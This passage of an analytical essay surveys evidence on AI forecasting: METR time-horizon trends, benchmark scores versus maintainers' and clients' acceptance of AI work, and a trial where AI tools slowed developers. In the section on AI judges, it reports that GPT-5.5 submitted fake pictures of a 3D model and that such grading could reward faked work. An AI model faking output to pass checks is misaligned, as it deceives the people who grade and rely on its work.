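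He started with an 80% horizon of one working month. He gave AI only a 25% chance of reaching it by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average. Even then, he expected AI to need around two more years (his median) to do all research engineering, and perhaps another three to 18 months to do all AI research. If the horizon doubled every 170 days, it would reach one month in mid-2029. Adding his middle estimates for the two later stages gives mid-2032, close to his overall median, though he did not present his reasoning as a calculation of this kind. It now seemed to him that AI could do all AI research before 2028 only if a breakthrough broke the trend.

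Greenblatt also gave an argument for moving the other way. Progress in 2025 was at or above the historical rate, which made it less likely that AI was near the top of an S-shaped curve and that progress would fade soon after GPT-4, as a sceptic could have argued before then. This gave forecasters more reason to extend the trend into the 2030s. He thought it could reasonably raise the chance of automation by 2033, but not by enough to offset the loss of the fast scenario.

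A reader of Wildeford's article drew a different conclusion from the steady trend. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. If a result on trend narrows the range without changing the mean, the median moves later. For example, if AGI is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 18 years, the mean is nine years and the median is six. If the range narrows to 5, 8 or 14 years, the mean is still nine but the median is eight.

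The reader thought the effect might be very small. It also depends on the mean staying the same. Greenblatt's argument is a reason to doubt that it would, because a steady trend also makes decades of stagnation less likely. Whether steady progress lengthens or shortens a forecast therefore depends on how much probability the forecaster had given to a jump and how much to a stall.

### How 2025 compared with other predictions

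Epoch AI compared predictions for 2025 with what happened in a review written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest had surveyed 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and online followers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Median prediction for end of 2025 | Result |
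|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their largest error was on Cybench, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 had predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the 2025 benchmarks gave neither group a clear reason to adopt the other's dates. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect high scores and still have a late median date.

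Greenblatt's fast scenario for August had included a score of 75% to 80% on Cybench and a nearly solved SWE-bench Verified. AI had passed the Cybench figure by the end of the year, and it passed the eight-hour time horizon the following February. The level of ability he had associated with a jump arrived about half a year later than in that scenario, through fast but fairly ordinary growth.

### A possible bump at o3

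Greenblatt put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 to that point, roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate. But he noted that a single jump could account for the faster growth. o3 came out seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon about 70% longer. Between o3 and GPT-5, the horizon grew at nearly its old pace.

In January 2026 METR re-measured these models on its expanded task set, and the bump became harder to see. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. Claude Opus 4.6 was measured later.

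| Model | Release | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 720 (318–3,960) |

Growth from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about 204 days on the original tasks, close to the historical average, and 137 days on the enlarged set. The enlarged set instead reduced the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, whose horizon was more than double GPT-5's on the original tasks but only 50% longer on the new ones. The apparent stall in August and the apparent surge in November therefore came partly from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon still did not jump on the enlarged set, though the upper end of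 its interval there is eight hours.

Forecasters in the autumn of 2025 had only the original measurements. In November METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. From o3 onward, however, the horizon was doubling only about every nine months. Also in November, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to 2030. METR did not publish its figure for Opus 4.5 until 19 December.

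### Slower growth at 80% reliability

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model that December, it extrapolated the 80% time horizon because an AI has to be fairly reliable to replace programmers. That horizon had grown more slowly than expected, which accounted for 0.6 years of the delay in the project's Superhuman Coder date, though the project noted that this left out Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%.

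A model can improve at one level of reliability and hardly move at the other. On METR's fitted curve, with natural logarithms, the two horizons have this ratio:

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

β is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's horizons of about 138 and 25 minutes have a ratio of 5.5, which makes β about 0.81. If a later model solved more long tasks but still failed some short ones, its curve would be flatter. With β at 0.6 the ratio is about ten, and the 50% horizon would have to rise by more than four-fifths just to keep the 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

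xAI's Grok 4 is an example. A reader of Greenblatt's July note pointed out that its 50% horizon was longer than o3's, at about 110 minutes against 92, while its 80% horizon was shorter, at 15 minutes against 20. Grok 4 had failed some tasks that take a person only a few seconds or minutes. Kokotajlo noted a stranger consequence of the fitting method, which is that a model can get better at one group of tasks and receive a shorter horizon. If the improvement is on easy tasks, for instance, the curve can become steeper and cross 50% sooner. He guessed that this made little difference in practice.

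The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two-minute and 30-minute tasks may explain part of the shortfall. By 2025 the leading 50% horizons had passed it, while the 80% horizons were only nearing its end, so growth at 80% would slow even if the models were improving steadily. If so, the project was right to expect slower growth from there, but anyone who extrapolated the earlier 80% trend would have been too optimistic from the start.

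### Measurements in 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described how quickly new results made her forecast outdated. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she thought there was only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

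METR was also running out of hard tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures left, METR could not tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to 50%, and the interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The difficulty of the longest tasks was also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

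METR first warned about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Kokotajlo had foreseen the problem in December. Longer tasks cost more to build, as does timing people on them, and he worried that METR would basically have given up by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether growth was steady or exploding.

Another difficulty is that METR bases its human times on paid workers who are skilled but new to the project, much like freelancers or new employees. Wiblin suggested that someone who already knew the software might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of all the tasks, an AI's time horizon would need to double 3.3 more times to match such an employee, which would take just over a year at four months per doubling.

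Errors like this affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating each human time as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

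ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, which Kokotajlo had also raised. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. They would finish those tasks sooner than the people who timed the easy tasks would have, so METR would underestimate the length of the long tasks and understate recent growth.

METR extended its measurements to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information's reporting, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

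The new tests also cover work that needs judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

A time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, is above Cotra's January forecast, below her March one and well above Greenblatt's. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would have given about 15 or 16 hours by that November. Nearly half of the gap between that figure and 40 hours, on a logarithmic scale, may come from the change of tasks, since METR's enlarged task set had already raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. The rest would come from faster growth. One more doubling at the latest rate would bring a two-week horizon by spring 2027, whereas Greenblatt had expected it around the start of 2028.

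The next table collects the estimates of the doubling time.

| Period | Doubling time | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Long run to 2025 | About 210 days | Redwood Research |
| 2024 | 185 days | Redwood Research |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | Redwood Research |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 165 days on the original tasks, 131 on the enlarged set | METR |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 109 days on the original tasks, 89 on the enlarged set | METR |
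| Mid-2024 to July 2026 | About four months | Wiblin |
| Latest, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | Faisal |

Greenblatt's yearly figures, 185 and 135 days, cover much of the same period as METR's 109 days, but both are higher. METR's fit includes Opus 4.5, which came out after he wrote, and a fit over two years depends heavily on the few models at either end. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the rate reported that November. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up more of companies' compute, but it had not slowed by November.

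Public models had also not sped up as much as METR's study of Anthropic might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already includes most of the fast trend. If time horizons everywhere had sped up in proportion, they would now double about every two months.

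The two results can both be right, because the Anthropic estimate concerns one company and uses a broader index of ability. But the time horizons of public models don't yet confirm a doubled pace.

### The shape of the trend and the distance left

In August 2025, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that doublings would speed up enough to halve the average doubling time before AI reached a one-month horizon, and he thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. With that speedup, AI would reach a one-month horizon in two years instead of four. If the first doubling took 170 days, each later one would have to take about a fifth less time than the one before.

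Greenblatt had three reasons for doubt. First, a plain exponential still fit the data well. Second, he thought full generality would appear only at horizons of a few months, because the skills people need for a task of several months also suffice for one of several years, while the skills for a day's or a week's work do not suffice for several months. Third, he expected AI to reach that point later than people do.

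In Kokotajlo's model, removing the bend delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the delay shrinks to about one year, even without the bend.

A forecaster who assumes both the four-month doubling time and a strong bend in the trend may be counting the same evidence twice, because the recent speed-up is one of the main reasons to suspect a bend. Kokotajlo also doubted that he should hold his other settings fixed. Changing the trend's shape changes what a given horizon means, and so perhaps the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

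*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) disputes that METR's data support an exponential trend. METR's original trend line fits its data very closely, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a close fit can't rule out a later slowdown. METR replies that its data show no sign of slowing, and that without one, tiny differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of where growth would level off. Growth since the paper appeared counts against any curve that would have flattened within the year.

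The increase from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes to a 40-hour week does not show whether doublings are getting shorter. It amounts to 3.5 doublings in at most about fifteen months, which fits either a constant doubling time of 135 days or one that began at 170 days and shortened by a fifth with each doubling. If doublings are shortening at that rate, the next would take only about eleven weeks, so measurements in 2027 could distinguish the two trends if METR's tasks stay hard enough.

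Cotra questioned whether forecasters need to follow the trend that far. A single bug fix is hard to divide between people, but a project of several months usually has smaller pieces that a team can share. If AI agents could divide up work as well as a good manager, an AI with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

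Even the hundred-year horizon that Kokotajlo considered for an Automated Coder is only about 11 doublings beyond 80 hours, which would take nearly three and a half years at the latest rate.

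## High benchmark scores, weak results on real work

Kokotajlo could take a hundred-year threshold seriously because an AI that completes month-long benchmark tasks may still be unable to do a month of someone's job. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic check, which much real work lacks. This concern led to one of the first forecast delays of 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February. According to the AI Futures Project, his main reason was "benchmarks and gaps", an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were then developing. The argument relied on estimates, but later that year researchers measured parts of the gap directly.

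### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, began with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could achieve in eight hours. The best AI scored about 0.6 in early 2025, and an S-shaped curve through past record scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. By the end of 2025, the best AI had reached 1.13.

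They expected an AI at that level to fall well short of a Superhuman Coder, so they set a series of increasingly hard milestones and estimated how many months of AI progress, at the 2024 pace, separated each from the next. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| What the AI must add after saturating RE-Bench | Lifland (median months) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
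| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Changes across files of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
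| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly and the full simulation included AI speeding up research along the way. The simulation's median date for the Superhuman Coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's estimates, late 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

The forecasters disagreed most about working without feedback. Jurkovic compared AI's results on METR's messier and tidier tasks. On messier tasks of under an hour, the best AI of February 2025 did about as well as an AI from November 2023 had done on tidier ones, a lag of 15 months. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. He still settled on an estimate of three months, because he expected that an AI able to handle very long projects would already have learned much of the missing skill.

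FutureSearch doubted that, without easily obtained feedback, AI would learn to plan as well as people. It pointed out that AI agents ran RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gave the company's overall median forecast as 2033, three years later than Lifland's.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which skills a job needs, so new gaps keep appearing once AI has crossed the first ones. One reply was that, although people had once thought chess would require general intelligence, earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen short of the real job. The last row of estimates in the table is meant to allow for unforeseen gaps. Nobody has data on how large this allowance should be, and the three estimates range from three months to more than a year.

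Kokotajlo moved his date later because of the argument, while Lifland moved his earlier because of early versions of the model built on it. How much an argument about gaps should change a forecast depends on how large a gap the forecaster had already assumed.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers don't usually accept a change to their software just because it works. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) measured how much this matters, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the tests that the original programmers had written. The agent's code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

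The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could merge it (add it to the software) without substantial further work. None of the 15 was ready, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such an attempt, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

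Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so its 38% pass rate on these slightly longer tasks was close to what METR's benchmark would predict. The tasks were therefore not unusually hard for the AI. Reviewers' requirements beyond working code lowered the agent's results.

The sample was so small that zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about half. METR's staff did the reviewing, the two projects have high standards, and the agent was basic.

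A larger study the following spring fixed several of these problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written the changes for software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

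Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check one solution, so the tests may reject others that also work. This was rare in METR's study. When the maintainers looked at attempts that had failed the tests, they found valid solutions to only one of 27 issues.

METR's time-horizon curve can be used to estimate roughly how much later a forecast should be if half of the work that passes tests is rejected. At an AI's 50% time horizon, half of its attempts pass the tests, so only a quarter would be good enough to merge. If acceptance falls with task length as steeply as test results do on GPT-5's curve, tasks have to be about four times shorter for half of the attempts to be good enough to merge. Reaching a one-month horizon for mergeable work would therefore take two more doublings, or about eleven months in the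 worked example with a doubling time of 170 days.

The true delay is probably shorter. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer revises a change after the reviewer comments on it. METR also thought better instructions would fix many of the faults.

### Two tests of paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported the year's most discouraging result. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork. The projects included animations, building designs, computer games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest had taken more than 100 hours.

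For each project, AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people then compared each result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects.

Many failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupt or empty files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some houses changed appearance from one drawing to the next.

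OpenAI had published a far more encouraging result in September. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals who averaged 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. The main results cover 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals in the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, 23 times its success rate on the Remote Labor Index.

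Looser grading doesn't obviously explain the difference, because both groups of researchers compared AI work with a professional's finished product and counted ties as successes. Longer projects might explain some of it. A typical freelance project takes 2.3 times as long as the median GDPval task, which takes five hours. If a project were 2.3 such tasks in a row, and GPT-5 had to succeed at all of them, its success rate would fall from 39% to 11%, still more than six times its actual rate on the freelance projects. But length may not matter much here. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later round of testing, the time a project had taken a person did not predict how hard it was for AI, although it does in programming.

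The kind of work probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own collection has much more design, video and 3D modelling. The agents' few successes were mostly in sound and image work, writing and simple data graphics. They did badly when they had to look at or operate what they had made to find mistakes, as an architect or game developer does.

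Both benchmarks leave out difficulties found in most jobs. GDPval's instructions tell the AI where to find the data and how to lay out the result, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The freelance projects also came with all the necessary information. Neither benchmark requires the AI to talk to a client or a colleague. Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that scores on such benchmarks should rise as AI becomes more useful, but that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

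GDPval also shows how a good score can yield only a small time saving. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But a professional needed 109 minutes on average to check the result, and would have to redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 did not beat the professional. With checking and redoing included, using GPT-5 would cut the average time per task from 404 minutes to about 360, a speedup of 1.12x.

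The Remote Labor Index is weak evidence about when the Automated Coder will arrive. Mazeika and colleagues excluded team projects, and they excluded back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because reviewers could not easily judge it in a web browser. METR's code reviews are a better guide to automated programming. The 2.5% result matters more for forecasts of AGI, which would have to match experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

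### Skills that did not carry over

AI companies had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also make models better at work that no program can check. Wiblin explains that this hope was reasonable because earlier training to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to nearly everything users asked for. Training in reasoning did not carry over in the same way to booking flights or organising events. Agents improved at the end of 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and the tools built around it, but Wiblin attributed any gain in independence to training on that kind of task rather than to skills carried over from mathematics.

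If companies can train models directly on messy real-world work, poor transfer from benchmarks to that work slows progress but doesn't stop it. Such training requires a way to grade the work. In August 2025 METR suggested that an AI judge might do this, which would make the gap between tests and human review less likely to be a lasting barrier.

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges to grade work on the Remote Labor Index. 新智元 reported that the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one task, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model. A company that used such judgements to train an AI would sometimes reward it for faked work.

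Running a business is even messier, because customers and suppliers respond to what the AI does. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took orders, but it sold some goods below cost, gave out discount codes when customers pressed for them, and lost money. One shop run by an old model is weak evidence, but the experiment tested dealing with people, which the two benchmarks of paid work leave out.

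Poor carry-over of skills from training to other tasks is a likely cause of the gaps that METR and Mazeika and colleagues measured. A forecaster who raises the threshold because agents fail at real work has therefore already accounted for most of this problem, and shouldn't raise the threshold again because training on mathematics didn't teach models how to book flights.

### A constant gap or a widening one

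All this evidence mainly affects the threshold. Suppose that an AI needs a benchmark horizon ten times as long as the real work it has to do. If that ratio, the gap, never changes, it works like a threshold ten times higher and delays the forecast by a fixed amount. If the gap keeps growing, it also lowers the rate at which useful ability grows:

1 ÷ doubling time on real work = 1 ÷ doubling time on benchmarks − 1 ÷ time for the gap to double

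The table shows the effect on the worked example, in which the benchmark horizon doubles every 170 days. In the last row the gap shrinks, so the final term changes sign.

| Gap between benchmarks and real work | Years to a one-month horizon on real work |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Tenfold and constant | 5.6 |
| Tenfold, doubling every two years | 7.3 |
| Tenfold, halving every two years | 4.5 |

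In his April 2025 estimates, Lifland treated the gap as roughly constant, and its size can be calculated from them in two ways. The first uses a simpler model that he and Jurkovic built alongside the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which only extrapolates the time horizon. For that simpler model, Lifland guessed that a Superhuman Coder needs a horizon of six months on real work, but ten years on METR's tasks. That is a 20-fold difference, or 4.3 doublings, which take 19 months at the doubling time he used. The second way is to add up the rows for complexity, feedback, parallel projects, specialisation and oversights in his column of the earlier table, which gives 17.6 months. The two methods don't measure exactly the same thing, but both put the delay at about a year and a half. Adding the two delays together would count most of the gap twice.

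METR's larger study offers some evidence that the gap was widening. The share of AI changes that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and METR called the evidence weak. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three projects, the gap appeared to be narrowing.

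The gap in percentage points between the test score and the acceptance rate can also widen while reviewers' standards and the quality of passing code stay the same. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests, and the test score rises from 40% to 80%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40% and the gap doubles from 20 points to 40.

Revenue, however, was much higher than forecasters expected. Respondents to the survey of 2025 forecasts described earlier were roughly right about most benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue rate of only $16 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Revenue is an indirect measure of useful ability, because customers may pay for tools that help them only a little. Still, revenue this high is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's usefulness was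 falling further behind its test scores.

### Results in 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index soon rose. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects acceptably, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the rise to stronger tools as well as newer models.

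The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes those tools. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. This addressed the agents' failure to notice their own mistakes. Fable 5's budget was up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models, because it cost more to run. That was still less than the $200 the median project had cost a client.

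In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen from one project in 40 to two in five in just over a year. For paid work with a clear brief, this is strong evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and real work does not simply keep widening. But the second-best model in Anthropic's table scored about half as much, so the latest part of the rise depends on a single model.

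Scores still depend heavily on the kind of work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, 3.5 times its score on the freelance projects. In 2025, GPT-5's two scores differed by a factor of 23, though on a different pair of benchmarks.

Tests that resemble ordinary jobs remain harder for AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. The AI had to gather the context for itself, and the researchers held it to the standard they expect of human work. In October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, which can still leave a manager with a lot to correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two newest, and none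 met the standard for an employee.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable answer and on open-ended ones. Hong's results are consistent with a large gap, but they cover too short a period to show that it is growing. The Remote Labor Index covers a longer period and uses people rather than programs to judge the work, yet its best score has risen very fast. If the gap is growing, it is more likely to be growing in work where the AI must first find out what is wanted.

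A gap of constant size now takes less time to close than it did in 2025, because AI is progressing faster. A tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings to close, which is 19 months at 170 days per doubling but 12 months at the November 2026 rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Lifland measured his gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace, when time horizons doubled about every 185 days. If the gaps close in step with time horizons, his 17.6 months shrink to between ten and eleven at the November 2026 rate.

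## The trial in which AI tools slowed developers down

AI tools may help programmers finish work sooner even if the tools can't do it alone. In July 2025, METR published a careful test of this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced developers on 246 of their own tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The work took 19% longer with the tools, which surprised almost everyone who had tried to predict the result.

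The developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

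Earlier studies of real programming work had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. But they measured output by counting lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without developers getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones could be done with AI, and by measuring only how long the tasks took.

The table converts the results into coding uplift, where 1x means no effect.

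| | Change in time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured change in completion time ran from 2% to 39% longer, or 0.98x to 0.72x the speed without AI. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, so the researchers used the developers' own predictions to correct for that.

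The developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take them with AI. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the times they later recorded. But they misjudged how much difference the AI made, and their estimates of that difference hardly changed after they had done the work.

### Possible explanations

The developers could ignore the AI at any time, so it could keep slowing them down only if they thought it was helping. Becker and colleagues considered 21 explanations for the slowdown and found supporting evidence for five, including this over-optimism. Two others were that the developers knew the code so well that AI had little to add, and that they relied on unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. One developer said that a line of code might have to stay because of some odd compatibility case, which was very hard to explain to a model.

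The other two explanations are the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers reported often having to make major changes to its code. In the labelled screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often.

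The researchers found evidence against six explanations, including outdated models, too little use of the AI and the choice of statistical method. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others. Developers did not clearly improve in their first 30 to 50 hours of use, though they might with much more practice.

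All this is tentative, because 16 developers are too few to divide reliably into groups. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to most programmers, since AI might well speed up people working on new projects or in unfamiliar code. They expected that more reliable models could help even the developers in the trial. Because the interval extends down to a 2% slowdown, the trial is good evidence that the AI of early 2025 gave this group little or no help, but much weaker evidence that it made their work take a fifth longer.

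### The effect on Lifland's forecast

Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the trial and partly because of corrections to his model. The AI Futures Project, which lists the trial as "downlift" (uplift below 1x), doesn't say how much of the two-year shift came from each.

The trial bears on how much AI already speeds up AI research. A rough formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 article by Greenblatt, shows how much that matters:

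pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (labour speedup)^0.55 + ⅓

The pace is 1 when AI gives no help. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, and the exponent is below 1 because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose a forecaster believed, as the developers did, that AI gave a speedup of 1.25x, and now believes it gives none. The pace falls from 1.09 to 1, and a milestone four years away arrives about four months later. This overstates the delay, because programming is only part of research.

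A larger delay requires the forecaster to expect less help from AI in later years too. The project's model at the time built this in, because it interpolated between the present speedup and a Superhuman Coder's, so lowering the present speedup lowered every value in between. But the trial provided no evidence about how fast uplift would grow, or how much of it an AI would need to replace a coding staff. The project made a larger cut to its estimate of early research automation that December because it had rebuilt the model.

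Low uplift can also be a sign that AI is further from automating programming than its benchmark scores imply. That could justify forecasting a longer delay, but it overlaps with the evidence that AI-written code can pass its tests and still not be fit to merge, because both findings result from AI's poor reliability in large projects.

### A second trial that missed the most useful cases

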